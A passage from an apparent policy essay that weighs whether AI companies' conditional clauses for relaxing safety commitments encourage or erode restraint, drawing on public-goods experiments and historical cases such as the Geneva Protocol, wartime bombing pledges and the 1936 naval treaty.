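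Even when expectations change, conduct may change only modestly. In another experiment, Danilov and Sliwka showed workers the efforts of ten selected predecessors. Under the fixed wage, one group saw an average effort of 60 and chose 37.4 on average, while another saw an average of 19 and chose 27.6. The 41-point difference in the efforts they saw produced a difference of about 10 points in their own, which was only weakly significant.

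Galbiati and colleagues describe an experiment by Tyran and Feld in which groups voted on whether to adopt a mild penalty. The penalty raised contributions more when the groups had chosen it themselves, because members learned from the vote that many others wanted to cooperate. A joining clause that several developers publicly endorsed would be more like that vote than like a fine chosen by a pessimistic observer.

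### How quickly disapproval can weaken

Participants in these laboratory experiments had little reason to fear public blame, but AI companies do, and a norm could weaken because their executives come to expect less blame for breaking it. *From Extreme to Mainstream* (Bursztyn, Egorov and Fiorin, 2020) shows that a little information can be enough to cause such a change.

In 2018, experimenters recruited 1,600 people from the Pittsburgh area. Some read that Donald Trump had won the metropolitan area in the 2016 election, and others read that Hillary Clinton had won the county. Both statements were true. The experimenters then offered participants a dollar to authorise a donation to an anti-immigration organisation. They guaranteed half of them anonymity and gave the rest reason to think that other local participants would see their decision.

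| Share who authorised the donation | Read that Clinton won | Read that Trump won |
|---|---|---|
| In private | 30% | 31% |
| In public | 20% | 33% |

The information about Trump removed people's reluctance to donate in public without changing what they did in private. It also raised their estimates of how many local voters would agree with an anti-immigrant statement, to 50.1%, compared with 42.6% among participants who read that Clinton had won. Bursztyn and colleagues asked for these estimates after the donation decision, so some participants may have adjusted them to justify what they had done.

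In a second experiment, on how people judge donors, about 1,800 Democrats each divided $2 between themselves and someone who had made the donation. They gave more to a public donor if they had learned that Trump won the donor's area, but the election result made no difference to how much they gave private donors. Bursztyn and colleagues argue that someone who donates publicly where the view is popular may only be giving in to local pressure, so others can infer less about the person's character from the donation.

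Something similar could happen if relaxation clauses became common. Executives who privately wanted to drop a safeguard would expect less condemnation, and critics might judge each company less harshly because it might only be keeping up with its rivals. This would mainly affect decisions that outsiders can see, such as releasing a model without filters. Sliwka's model, by contrast, predicts more damage to hidden work such as security. Both predictions could be right, because conformity can influence people even when nobody is watching, while fear of blame affects only what others might see.

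However, one company's clause is much weaker evidence of what others think than an election, which combines the choices of many thousands of people. Pittsburgh's residents were also divided on immigration, so a modest change in perceived opinion could make a minority view look like an even split. If nearly everyone in AI condemned a release without safeguards, a change of the same size would still leave a large majority appearing to condemn it.

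### Rules with little force behind them

A safety framework is closer to a rule than to news about public opinion, though the penalties for breaking one are often weak or uncertain. Switzerland offers a test of whether a rule matters when its penalty is small. Five Swiss cantons once legally required people to vote, with a fine that was usually less than a dollar, and four later repealed the requirement. Funk (2004), in *Is there an expressive function of Law?*, compared turnout in national parliamentary elections from 1951 to 1999 and found that it fell by six to ten percentage points on average after repeal.

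Saving a dollar is unlikely to explain the fall in turnout after repeal. When cantons introduced postal voting, which saved people a trip to the polls, turnout didn't rise significantly. Funk concludes that the law had supported a sense of civic duty. The effect of repeal varied widely, though. Turnout fell by between 5 and nearly 20 points in Aargau, St Gallen and Thurgau, but the change in Zurich was not significant. Turnout fell most where it had been highest before repeal.

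The pattern rests on only four repeals and could have other causes. In Zurich, turnout was already falling unusually fast, so the loss of the voting habit may have led to the repeal. Even so, the Swiss case quite closely resembles Anthropic's removal, in February 2026, of its promise to pause, a formal duty that outsiders could hardly have enforced. Funk's result suggests that such a promise can influence people anyway, and that removing it does most harm among those who took it seriously.

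Funk measured voting, which can change for reasons other than a norm. Lane, Nosenzo and Sonderegger (2023), in *Law and Norms*, measured norms directly in experiments with 7,000 people in Britain, the United States and China. They asked how socially appropriate various acts were and compared acts just below and just above a legal limit. For example, where the limit for drivers is 0.08% blood alcohol, driving at 0.079% is almost as dangerous as driving at 0.081%, but only the first is legal. Participants could earn money by matching other people's judgements, so they had a reason to report the shared view rather than their own.

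In a 2021 draft, Lane and colleagues report experiments showing that laws can change norms, but not always. Perceived appropriateness dropped sharply at the legal limit for sex with minors, selling alcohol to minors and carrying undeclared cash across a border, but the drop was weaker or absent for drink-driving and speeding. They found some evidence that the differences depended on whether people thought offenders acted intentionally and whether the authorities could detect them. Arbitrary thresholds with no legal meaning had no such effect.

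A relaxation clause also draws a line between when a company may relax its commitments and when it may not. As critics fear, this may make relaxing after a rival's confirmed lapse seem more acceptable, but it could also make relaxing without one seem less acceptable, because the company would be breaking its own terms. The arbitrary thresholds give some reason to doubt both effects. A line seems to need authority to change what people find acceptable, and one that a company drew for itself and can redraw may not have much.

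Expectations may matter only in some kinds of competition. Bohnet and Cooter's *Expressive Law* describes experiments in which players learned that one choice carried a possible penalty. Announcing the penalty moved players to the better outcome in a coordination game, where each player does best by matching the others. It had no effect in a prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by defecting whatever the others do. A developer that would hold back if its rivals did is playing something like the coordination game, so news about those rivals could change its decision. The same news would not change the decision of a developer that would race regardless.

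### How one clause can move two readers in opposite directions

The cooperative players in Siena were discouraged because they had hoped their partners would cooperate more. The effect of an announcement depends on what its audience already believed, so two people can read the same clause and reasonably revise their expectations of others in opposite directions.

Suppose a reader thinks a developer might be one of three kinds (all figures here are invented). A firm developer will certainly keep its safeguards for the next year. A conditional developer will relax them only after a confirmed lapse by a rival. The reader puts the chance of that at 20%, so a conditional developer has an 80% chance of keeping its safeguards. A loose developer will relax them whenever competition gets difficult, and has only a 30% chance of keeping them.

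A believer in the company's pledge thinks there is an 80% chance that the company is firm, a 10% chance that it is conditional and a 10% chance that it is loose. The believer therefore puts the chance that the safeguards survive the year at 91%. A sceptic, who never thought the company was firm, thinks there is a 25% chance that it is conditional and a 75% chance that it is loose, and so puts the chance that the safeguards survive at 42.5%.

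The company now publishes a relaxation clause, which a firm developer would not do. If the wording is narrow, a conditional developer might be three times as likely as a loose one to publish it, because a loose developer wouldn't want to have to prove a rival's lapse or admit its own adjustment. The believer, who gave even odds between conditional and loose, now gives three to one in favour of conditional. The sceptic, who gave three to one in favour of loose, now gives even odds. The table also shows the results for less informative or more suspicious wording.

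| What the reader knows | Believer's estimate | Sceptic's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| No clause yet | 91% | 42.5% |
| A clause that conditional developers are three times as likely to write | 67.5% | 55% |
| A clause that both kinds are equally likely to write | 55% | 42.5% |
| A clause that loose developers are three times as likely to write | 42.5% | 35% |

A stated condition disappoints people who already expected restraint, however it is worded, and it reassures sceptics only if it uses wording that a developer with lax standards would tend to avoid. Consistent with this, Huppert and colleagues found that a narrow exception reduces trust in a speaker much less than a vague one does.

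The narrow clause's effect on a rival's conduct depends on how confident the rival must be that others will hold back. In the worked example about bad news, the developer held back if it expected at least half of its rivals to do so. At that threshold, if developers treat this company as typical, the clause leaves a believing developer willing to hold back and leads a sceptical one to start holding back. If both needed to expect restraint from 70% of rivals, the same clause would lead the believing developer to stop holding back and would not change the sceptical one's conduct, so it would only do harm.

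The clause can also change what readers expect of the other rivals. Suppose readers think OpenAI puts the chance of a careless release by a rival at 30%, and each moves their own estimate halfway towards that figure. A reader who had thought the chance was 10% raises it to 20%, while one who had thought it was 60% lowers it to 45%. So even if the clause reassured people who distrusted OpenAI, it could make readers who had thought the risk was low more worried about the other rivals.

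### Which audiences could be surprised

There is little direct evidence of what any of the relevant audiences believed before they read these clauses. Nobody appears to have surveyed rival executives, whose expectations matter most to the argument about spreading pessimism. They know the pressures on their own companies and could already have read Anthropic's similar exception, so they were probably closer to the sceptic than to the believer. They might still have learned something from OpenAI's promise to verify a lapse before responding, or from its apparent opinion of a competitor they knew less well.

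Of Anthropic's staff, those who joined because of its original promises had the most confidence to lose. They may also be the most likely to object to a risky launch, so a loss of confidence among them could do more harm than an equal gain among sceptics would offset.

Regulators' beliefs are harder to infer. The lawmakers who drew on the companies' frameworks presumably saw some value in them, but they made publication compulsory for some developers, which showed that they didn't want to rely entirely on goodwill. An official deciding whether voluntary promises are enough could find a relaxation clause discouraging but useful, because it strengthens the case for a rule that would bind every company. Lower expectations of voluntary restraint might then lead to more restraint overall.

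Most people have probably never read a safety framework, and if Olson is right that few trust the industry, their expectations could not have fallen much. But people who hear about a clause from a headline may learn only that a company might relax its safeguards, not what it must confirm or disclose first. To them, a narrow clause could look like one that a lax developer would write.

Each announcement also changes these starting points. After Anthropic's 2026 rewrite, a similar clause from another developer would probably disappoint fewer people, and a developer that made an unconditional promise would probably need stronger evidence to convince people.

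## Whether a condition sustains cooperation or supplies an excuse

If most people already hold back only as long as others do, a developer that publishes a condition for its restraint may just be describing how cooperation normally works. Its duty would then have depended on others all along, so critics would be wrong to say that the condition had turned the duty into a bargain. But a condition also gives the developer a motive to think badly of its rivals, because a careless rival would free it to relax its own restraint.

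### How many people cooperate conditionally

Economists study this kind of cooperation with the public-goods game. *Social Preferences, Beliefs and the Dynamics of Free Riding in Public Good Experiments* (Fischbacher and Gächter, 2009) uses a version in which four players receive 20 tokens each and decide how many to put into a common project. Each token contributed pays every player 0.4 tokens, so it produces 1.6 tokens in total but returns only 0.4 to the contributor. If all four give everything, each ends up with 32 tokens. If one player keeps everything while the other three give everything, that player ends up with 44 and the others with 24. Four players who cared only about their own earnings would give nothing and finish with 20 each.

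Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001), in *Are people conditionally cooperative?*, measured how far people's contributions depend on what others give. Participants filled in a table stating how much they would give for each average contribution by the others, from 0 to 20 tokens. A random draw decided whose table would count for real money. Half the participants were conditional cooperators, who gave more when others gave more. About a third were free-riders, who gave nothing whatever the others gave. Thöni and Volk (2018), in *Conditional cooperation*, pooled 17 replications, which included more than 7,000 individual observations. They also found that conditional cooperation was the predominant pattern and that free-riding was frequent.

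These results favour the defenders of published conditions. Only a few of Fischbacher and Gächter's participants gave a fixed positive amount regardless of what others gave. A developer with a published condition therefore looks like a typical cooperator, and one that promised restraint regardless of what its rivals did would be unusual. In the rule from earlier sections, most of a typical cooperator's motive comes from s·q, which depends on what it expects of others, and little comes from v, which doesn't. A rival that understood this would learn little from a clause stating that a developer's restraint is conditional.

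But there are reasons to doubt that half of all people live by the principle "I will if you will". Katuščák and Miklánek (2022), in *What drives conditional cooperation in public good games?*, gave participants a similar table, but in one version the numbers were averages of three random numbers unrelated to anyone's contribution. Many participants still gave more when the number was higher. They estimate that confusion, a tendency to follow whatever number is shown, and similar factors account for at least 40% of the conditional cooperation that these experiments measure. Most of the rest came from a dislike of unequal earnings. Conformity explained a little, and the wish to repay kindness or unkindness explained almost nothing.

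The experiments show that people's contributions tend to rise and fall together, but they are weaker evidence that people think matching is right. A company that relaxes its restraint because it hates falling behind resembles the participants who disliked unequal earnings, and it isn't following a norm in the strict sense.

People also match other players in some games but not all. *Social Preferences and the Variability of Conditional Cooperation* reports on games in which one player moves first and the other responds. Most second movers changed their strategy between games. They returned cooperation more often when they had less to gain by defecting and when defecting would hurt the first player more. Developers that match one another's safeguards while the commercial stakes are modest might therefore stop as the stakes rise, even if no developer changes its policy.

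### Why matching tends to unravel

In experiments, cooperation usually doesn't hold steady, even in groups where most people cooperate conditionally. Fischbacher and Gächter had 140 students in Zurich fill in the table and also play ten rounds of the game, with new groups each round. Contributions started at about 8 tokens and fell by about 0.64 tokens a round.

The main cause of the decline in contributions was that conditional cooperators (55% of the participants) mostly gave somewhat less than they expected others to give. Free riders (23%) were a smaller factor. When Fischbacher and Gächter simulated the game with identical players who all followed the average table, contributions fell almost as they had before, until near the end.

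The average participant's table was close to a straight line:

own contribution = 0.956 + 0.425 × others' average contribution

Suppose everyone follows this line and expects the others to repeat what they did in the previous round. If contributions start at 8 tokens, they fall to 4.4 in the second round, 2.8 in the third and 2.1 in the fourth, then settle at about 1.7. If everyone instead matched the others exactly, contributions would stay at 8. Real contributions fell more slowly than the line predicts, partly because people revised their expectations gradually.

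The same arithmetic applies to the argument that one company's pessimism could spread. Suppose an announcement lowers everyone's expectation from 8 tokens to 6. Players who match exactly will all give 6 from then on, so the announcement does lasting damage, but players who follow the average line end up at about 1.7 wherever they start, so it only gets them there sooner. Fischbacher and Gächter also found that expectations fell because contributions had fallen, rather than because people grew more pessimistic on their own. If AI developers are similar, critics should worry about imperfect matching at least as much as about discouraging announcements.

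As written, AI companies' clauses require closer matching than this. In its main joining clause, Anthropic promises to match or exceed the risk reduction of careful competitors. OpenAI's clause requires it to remain more protective than the careless rival it is responding to. A developer that kept either promise would not fall a little further behind in each round.

OpenAI's clause has a different weakness because it uses a single rival for comparison instead of the average. If five developers had safeguards at level 10 on an invented scale and one dropped to level 2, a developer that matched the average of the other four would drop to level 8. A developer that only had to stay above the lowest rival could drop to level 3, and so could the remaining three if they had the same clause. OpenAI's assessment of overall risk might prevent so large a drop, but the comparison with the rival would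 not.

In the basic public-goods game, players can respond to a free rider only by giving less themselves, which also hurts everyone who has been contributing. Fischbacher and Gächter conclude that groups need something more to sustain cooperation, such as punishment, rewards or communication. Relaxing safeguards in response to a careless rival likewise hurts those who have been careful, unless the prospect of it deters the first lapse.

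### Conditions that a computer carries out

Some experiments let people announce their conditions for cooperating and then enforce those conditions. Reischmann (2015), in *Conditional vs. Voluntary Contribution Mechanism*, put students in Heidelberg into groups of five for 20 rounds. In each round, every player had 10 points and either kept or invested all of them. Each investment paid 6 points to every member of the group. In some groups, players chose directly whether to invest. In others, they could say that they would invest only if at least one, two, three or four others did. A computer then found the largest number of players who could invest without violating anyone's condition, and invested their points for them.

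The condition removes the incentive to free-ride. When all five players invest, each earns 30 points. In an ordinary group, a player who expects the other four to invest can keep her points and earn 34, a gain of 4. But if the other four have all said "only if everyone else does", keeping her points cancels their investments too, and she earns 10, which is 20 less than if she had invested.

In the last ten rounds, players invested 93% of the time with conditional offers and 60% of the time without them. Reischmann also ran a harder version in which each player had a 20% chance of getting no benefit from the project. Players knew whether they themselves would benefit, but not whether the others would. Those who did benefit invested 81% of the time with conditional offers and 53% of the time without them. Investment declined over time only in the groups without conditional offers. Near the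 end of the harder version, however, a few players tried to free-ride on groups with conditional offers that had been cooperating. Because everyone's investment depended on everyone else's, cooperation in those groups collapsed at once.

A later study, *The conditional contribution mechanism for repeated public goods* (Oechssler, Reischmann and Sofianos, 2022), found a smaller advantage. Players could offer any amount on the condition that the group's total reached some figure. When they knew one another's circumstances, almost 80% of outcomes were efficient, meaning that nobody could have done better without someone else doing worse. Contributions were also higher than under ordinary giving. When players lacked this information, ordinary giving did equally well. AI developers don't know exactly what restraint would cost their rivals, so the second result is probably more relevant.

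Heitzig, Oechssler and colleagues (2023), in *Improving International Climate Policy via Mutually Conditional Binding Commitments*, propose that states make commitments of this kind. They argue that unconditional national pledges have allowed too much free-riding. Both their proposal and the laboratory results depend on the commitments being binding.

If Reischmann's players could take their points back after the computer had invested them, each player would gain 4 points by withdrawing, however many of the others stayed in. With the other four staying in, for example, she would again earn 34 by withdrawing and 30 by staying. Everyone could enter the condition, see it satisfied and then withdraw, so the condition would give a selfish player no reason to cooperate.

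Developers' clauses are closer to this revocable version. No outside party carries out Anthropic's joining clause, and Anthropic can rewrite it before it takes effect. If a company kept its word, it would do so because of conscience, reputation or the law, and these could equally hold it to an unconditional promise. The laboratory results therefore give little support to a published condition unless someone can enforce it. A conditional offer may still let a company show that it is willing to hold back without the risk of being the only one to do so.

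*Climate Leadership by Conditional Commitments* (Helland, Hovi and Sælen, 2018) tested a situation with an obvious leader, who made a promise that depended on what the other three players contributed. The promise could raise contributions if it was credible and if keeping it would make a substantial difference to the followers. But each of these factors had a significant effect only when the leader did not receive a disproportionate share of the gains.

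If every developer slowed down together, the one with the best model would keep its lead. A rival might therefore suspect that a leading company's offer to slow down if others do is mainly self-serving. The same offer from a company in third or fourth place could be more persuasive, but the leaders would have less reason to care whether that company followed through.

### What the public makes of conditional pledges

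Governments make conditional promises about climate change that are not carried out automatically and that later governments can abandon. In *Conditionality and the Politics of Climate Change*, Aklin, Buntaine and Mildenberger (2023) report that more than 120 countries have made part of their Paris Agreement pledges conditional on foreign money or on what other countries do. They surveyed over 10,000 people in ten countries in October 2021 to find out whether hearing about another country's conditional pledge makes people want their own country to do more.

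Each respondent first said how far their country should promise to cut emissions by 2030. Later, they read about a foreign country's pledge, which the researchers had adjusted to fit that answer, and answered the question again. The table shows the results, taking for example a respondent who originally wanted a 40% cut. It compares each pledge with a foreign promise to cut emissions by 40% regardless of what others did.

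| Foreign country's pledge | Cut the respondent then wanted at home |
|---|---|
| 30%, whatever others do | Smaller |
| 30%, plus 10% if others agree to the same | Smaller |
| 40%, plus 10% if others agree to the same | No larger |
| 50%, whatever others do | Slightly larger |

In the second row, the foreign country offers 40% in total, as much as the respondent had wanted, but making the last part conditional still reduced people's ambition. In the third row, it offers more than the respondent had wanted, and the offer had no positive effect. Only the unconditional promise in the last row raised ambition. This experiment comes closer to testing an announced condition than the others discussed so far, and its results support the critics. They also suggest that the conditional part of a joining clause may do little to encourage others, however generous it is.

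Respondents judged conditions more favorably when their own country set them. They had read that countries needed to cut emissions by 30% on average to keep the planet safe. For less ambitious pledges, they preferred their country to promise the whole cut unconditionally. For the most ambitious pledges, making the last 10% conditional raised support by about 5 percentage points. Aklin and colleagues conclude that conditional pledges appeal mainly to audiences at home. By analogy, a developer's conditional pledge might reassure investors that the company won't bear an unfair burden but do nothing to make rivals more careful.

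Tingley and Tomz found little support in 26 countries in 2014 for doing less on climate change when other countries did less, although the public-goods experiments suggest that people would want this. Learning that other countries were doing too little did not make people much less willing to act, but learning that others were doing more raised their ambition. For *Commitment-Failures Are Unlikely to Undermine Public Support for the Paris Agreement*, Beiser-McGrath and Bernauer surveyed about 3,000 people each in China and the United States. Respondents cared how much other countries contributed when they judged the design of an agreement, but other countries' failures were unlikely to destroy their support for it.

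The evidence is mixed. In the table above, hearing of a weaker foreign pledge did lower people's ambition. Aklin and colleagues also cite surveys in France, Germany, Britain and the United States in which people wanted other countries to reciprocate, apparently out of a concern for fairness. Still, climate opinion looks much less conditional than contributions in a laboratory do. Respondents may have seen reducing emissions as something their country owed to the world, whereas participants in a laboratory game owe nothing to the three strangers they play with. If people think of AI safety as these respondents thought of emissions, they don't already hold the conditional norm that a developer invokes when it ties its safeguards to its rivals'.

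However, someone answering a survey doesn't pay for a factory to cut its emissions. An executive who has to give up a product launch may be more like a player with tokens to lose. The surveys are better evidence about what the public would accept from a company than about what its competitors will do.

### Convenient beliefs about rivals

In the games discussed so far, players knew what the others contributed, or at least had no reason to prefer one belief about it to another. A developer with a relaxation clause has a reason to prefer believing that a rival is careless, because that finding may let it launch sooner.

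*Conveniently Upset* (Di Tella, Perez-Truglia and colleagues, 2015) tested whether people adjust their beliefs about others to suit themselves. One player could take tokens from a partner, and the partner could accept a side payment, in effect a bribe, in return for reducing the total available to both. The experimenters let some players take more tokens than others could, without drawing attention to the difference. Those players took more, and they were also more likely to believe that their partner had accepted the side payment.

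A partner's corruption would have made taking the tokens seem fairer, so players who could take more had a stronger motive to believe in it. The tendency persisted even when the experimenters offered a prize for accuracy, which suggests that some players had deceived themselves and weren't just making excuses. People might also mislead others deliberately. Andreoni and Sanchez discuss how someone who doesn't want to give can make the refusal look less selfish by conveying a belief that the recipient doesn't deserve help.

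Either kind of distortion could affect OpenAI's clause. OpenAI must rigorously confirm a rival's lapse, but it is also the one that checks and decides which safeguards count as "comparable". That judgment is open to dispute if, for example, one company filters requests strictly but guards its weights loosely, while another does the opposite. Because outsiders see little of a company's security, a team that wants to launch might treat a lack of published detail as a sign that a rival's security is poor.

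Even a modest bias could matter, because a single careless rival is enough to trigger the clause. Suppose a developer has four rivals, all of them careful, and an impartial reviewer would wrongly judge any one of them careless 5% of the time. If the errors are independent, the reviewer has a 19% chance of wrongly finding at least one careless rival. If the wish to launch raises the error rate to 15%, that chance rises to 48%. Anthropic's main joining clause applies only if all the rivals are careful, so the biased reviewer would wrongly keep it from taking effect 48% of the time.

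A mistake of this kind can also give other developers a real reason to relax. If OpenAI wrongly decided that a rival was careless and relaxed its own safeguards, a third developer with a similar clause could point to OpenAI's relaxation to justify its own. With five careful developers each judging the other four, even the impartial error rate of 5% would give a 64% chance that at least one of them wrongly finds a rival careless, if their errors were independent. In practice their errors would overlap because they would be looking at much the same evidence, so the chance would be lower. But overlapping errors would also lead several developers to relax at once.

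Biased judgement could bring back the gradual decay that promises of exact matching are supposed to prevent. Suppose two developers each promise to match the other's safeguards, but each gives the other credit for only 90% of what it does. If both start at 100 on some scale, they fall to 90, then to 81, and after ten adjustments to 35. Neither has knowingly broken its promise, and each can honestly complain that the other did less than its share. A minimum that didn't depend on rivals, such as the existing safeguards that Anthropic promises to maintain, would stop the decline at that level.

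Companies have some defences against this bias that Di Tella's players lacked. Several people would have to agree that a rival was careless, and some of them might gain nothing from an early launch. OpenAI would also have to acknowledge the adjustment publicly, so the accused rival could respond with evidence. But colleagues who all hold shares in the company have similar reasons to believe the accusation. A prize for accuracy did not remove the bias in the experiment, so telling reviewers to be rigorous may not remove it either. An outside assessor with nothing to gain from the launch would be less prone to it.

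Critics can't blame the published condition for every such excuse. Di Tella's players had no rule allowing them to take more from a corrupt partner, and they found the excuse anyway. Executives at a company with no relaxation clause can persuade themselves just as easily that their rivals are reckless, without showing anyone the evidence. A clause makes the excuse more respectable by writing it into policy. But if the clause also requires the company to name the rival, publish its reasons and answer objections, it may make the excuse harder to use than it would be in private.

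## What happened when rival states announced conditional restraint

Governments published conditions on their own restraint long before AI companies did, and historians can now compare what those governments announced with what they did. In most of the cases below, a rival broke the condition, or arguably did, and the government that had set it had to decide whether to respond.

### Poison gas

The Geneva Protocol of 17 June 1925 bans the use of poison gas and bacteriological weapons in war, but not making or storing them. The parties agreed to be bound "as between themselves". Zanders (2025) explains in *The 1925 Geneva Protocol* that this made the Protocol a contract. A state owed restraint only to the other parties, and if one of them used gas, its opponent could reply in kind. Many governments spelled this out in reservations when they ratified, typically stating that they would cease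 to be bound towards any state whose forces, or whose allies' forces, failed to comply. These reservations were relaxation clauses, and NTI's *Geneva Protocol* describes the result as a no-first-use agreement.

When war began in September 1939, Britain asked Germany whether it would observe the Protocol. Germany said it would, but reserved "full liberty of action" if its enemies did not, according to Hansard's *War and civilians german declarations* (1939). Germany later murdered enormous numbers of people with gas in its camps, but neither country used gas against the other's forces or cities.

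The condition for using gas had arguably been met, so this is less clearly a success for conditional restraint than it looks. Japan used gas in China, and by the end of 1941 Japan was Germany's ally in a war against Britain. Read literally, Britain's reservation then allowed it to use gas against Germany. The United States had not ratified the Protocol, but in June 1942 Roosevelt warned Japan that if it kept using gas in China, America would retaliate in kind. Reports of Japanese gas attacks continued, but the United States never retaliated with gas.

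Private discussions suggest several motives for restraint. Robert Harris and Jeremy Paxman's *A Higher Form of Killing* (1982) describes a British proposal of June 1940 to spray gas on German troops if they landed in England, whether or not Germany had used it first. An army staff officer objected that Britain would lose the moral advantage of keeping its pledges, and that retaliation would be serious on a crowded island. He was appealing to both v and d in the earlier rule. Churchill favoured the plan anyway, but the invasion never came. Germany had nerve agents that the Allies lacked. According to post-war accounts, one of its leading chemists told Hitler in 1943 that the Allies probably had them too, so Germany may have been deterred partly by a mistaken belief.

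A threat of retaliation protected only countries that could retaliate. Italy used mustard gas in Ethiopia in 1935 and 1936, although both countries were parties to the Protocol. Ethiopia had no gas to retaliate with. Italian officials defended their methods as reprisals for Ethiopian atrocities, none of which involved gas. Iraq later used gas repeatedly against Iran. Zanders notes that the Protocol still gave the United Nations a legal basis for investigating in that war.

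Over the following decades, states gave up the right to retaliate. The United Nations' *Protocol for the Prohibition of the Use in War of Asphyxiating, Poisonous* (1972) records that Ireland withdrew its reservations in February 1972, and Zanders reports that most states with reservations have now withdrawn them. They did so to avoid contradicting the 1972 convention on biological weapons and the 1993 convention on chemical weapons. Parties to these conventions promise "never under any circumstances" to use the weapons, so one state's violation doesn't release the others.

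On the way to the 1993 ban on chemical weapons, the United States had to stop making its full disarmament conditional on other states joining. In 1989 it offered to destroy 98% of its chemical weapons under a treaty that included the Soviet Union, but wanted to keep the last 2% until every state capable of making such weapons had joined. Any one of those states could therefore have delayed full American disarmament indefinitely by staying out. In May 1991 President George H. W. Bush dropped that demand and renounced retaliation with chemical weapons, effective once the treaty came into force. Negotiators finished the text in 1992.

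The norm grew stricter over those decades. It should have decayed if reservations had caused motivational crowding out, with governments coming to see gas as permissible whenever somebody else had used it. The reservations may still have slowed the change, and other factors contributed to the final step. The Cold War was ending, armies had little use for gas, and the 1993 convention provided for inspectors and the destruction of stockpiles. But a published condition evidently didn't prevent an unconditional norm from developing later. That norm has also survived violations. International investigators found that Syria's air force used sarin and chlorine after Syria joined the convention in 2013, and no other party claimed that this entitled it to use them too.

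### Bombing

On 1 September 1939, the day Germany invaded Poland, President Roosevelt asked the governments that might be drawn into the war to affirm that they would "in no event, and under no circumstances" bomb civilian populations or undefended cities. In the same sentence of his telegram, preserved as U.S. Department of State's *740.00116 European War 1939/19a* (1939), he made the promise depend on all their opponents observing the same rule.

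The replies were also conditional. The British Embassy in Washington (1939) repeated Roosevelt's condition almost word for word. Bullitt (1939) reported from Paris, in *740.00116 European War 1939/4*, that France said it had already limited its air force to military targets and reserved the right to take any action it thought appropriate if the enemy did not do the same. Hitler wrote that he "unconditionally" endorsed the request, but called it a "self-evident prerequisite" that opposing air forces follow the same rule.

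A British minister later told Parliament that German aircraft had bombed Warsaw six times on 1 September (Hansard, *HC Deb 01 December 1943 vol 395 cc379-80W*, 1943). By the middle of the month, Poland was reporting thousands of civilians dead or wounded in places without much military importance. In his *Message to the President of Poland on Bombing of Civilians* (1939), Roosevelt said he was deeply shocked. Germany's defence appears in a communiqué that Kirk (1939) forwarded from Berlin in *740.00116 European War 1939/52*. It complained that Polish authorities were urging the inhabitants of open towns to resist German troops, and on this argument a town whose inhabitants were fighting was no longer an open town.

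The bombing of Poland released Britain from its promise only if the promises covered every front. When a member of the House of Lords asked about this, the Foreign Secretary, Lord Halifax, said he could see no geographical limit in Germany's declaration. Britain and France could therefore have treated the bargain as broken from the first day, but they refrained from bombing German towns for eight months. They had practical reasons to wait, since their bomber forces were weaker than they wanted and they feared what the German air force could do to London and Paris.

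Restraint broke down in stages after Germany attacked in the west on 10 May 1940. German bombers destroyed the centre of Rotterdam on 14 May, and the next day the British War Cabinet authorised attacks on industrial targets in the Ruhr. Richard Overy's *The Bombing War* (2013) gives less weight to retaliation in explaining this decision than to the military crisis in France and to Churchill, who had just become prime minister and was more willing to use the bombers than his predecessor. On 24 August German aircraft bombed central London, probably by mistake. Britain bombed Berlin the following night and on several nights afterwards. In early September Hitler promised to erase British cities and began the sustained bombing of London, and by then each government could describe its bombing as a reply to the other's.

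Britain had also announced something like an unconditional limit. Chamberlain, Churchill's predecessor, said that whatever others did, Britain would never attack women, children and other civilians "for purposes of mere terrorism", according to the Otago Daily Times' *Bombing Open Towns* (1939). Because the promise depended on the purpose of an attack, Britain could hardly break it openly without admitting that terror was the aim. In February 1942 Bomber Command was directed to concentrate on the morale of the German population, especially industrial workers. Ministers kept telling the public that the raids were aimed at military and industrial targets. Britain never formally withdrew the promise, but by then it had no visible effect on the bombing.

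These events give critics of conditions some support. The condition gave governments a justification for each step of the escalation, including governments that had wanted to bomb cities anyway. But Germany, which committed the first breach, promised restraint and attacked Warsaw within the same few days, and a more categorical promise from Hitler would hardly have been more reliable.

### Battleships

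The Second London Naval Treaty of 1936 is the closest of these cases to OpenAI's clause, because its signatories worried about a rival outside the agreement. The United States, Britain and France limited their new battleships to 35,000 tons. Japan had walked out of the negotiations and did not sign. The treaty text, reproduced in NavWeaps' *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament*, contains two conditions that were important because Japan was absent.

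The Second London Naval Treaty of 1936 set a maximum gun calibre of 14 inches, which would rise automatically to 16 if any party to the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 had not accepted that limit by 1 April 1937. Japan did not accept it, so the limit rose.

The other condition, Article 25, became known as the escalator clause. If a state outside the treaty authorised, built or acquired a ship that broke the limits, each signatory could depart from them as far as it thought its national security required. A departing signatory first had to notify the others, "stating precisely" what it proposed and why. All the signatories would then consult to keep any departures as small as possible, and none could depart until three months after the first notice. OpenAI's clause requires a public announcement, but has no waiting period and no duty to consult other developers.

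Rumours circulated in early 1938 that Japan was building giant battleships. The United States asked Japan about its plans, and on 12 February Japan refused to disclose them. In a reply quoted by ibiblio, Japan argued that sharing information would do nothing for disarmament without limits on the number of ships.

The signatories now suspected that Japan was building such ships but had no proof. At a meeting in London, the French representative said that his government couldn't establish it with certainty. He asked the British and Americans to consider how the first departure from the treaty would affect the countries that still meant to keep to it. Johnson sent his statement to Washington in *500.A15A5 Construction/124*. The American government privately agreed that there was "no completely convincing evidence" of a violation by an outsider, in an instruction printed as U.S. Department of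 State's *500.A15A5 Construction/127*. It preferred to rely on a different article, about general changes of circumstance. U.S. Department of State's *500.A15A5 Construction/133* shows that it eventually accepted Article 25 and proposed to give Japan's refusal to share information as the reason, in place of the violation that the clause required.

Britain and the United States invoked the clause at the end of March, but France said it would not build bigger ships unless another European power did, according to Papers Past's *Navy Strength*. The same report said Japanese naval circles regretted the American decision and warned that Japan would have to build larger ships if others did. Evening Post's *Japan Not Replying* (1938) reported that Japan did not intend to reply to the notes.

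The warning was disingenuous, because Japan had laid down the *Yamato* in November 1937. The Japanese navy concealed the ship's 18.1-inch guns by calling them a special type of 16-inch gun. According to NavWeaps, American analysts first identified them in February 1944, from an aerial photograph. They estimated that the ship displaced at least 60,000 tons, which was at least 71% over the treaty limit. The signatories had therefore been right to suspect Japan, but they couldn't have shown it in 1938, and if they had been wrong, they would have raised the limit because of a ship that didn't exist.

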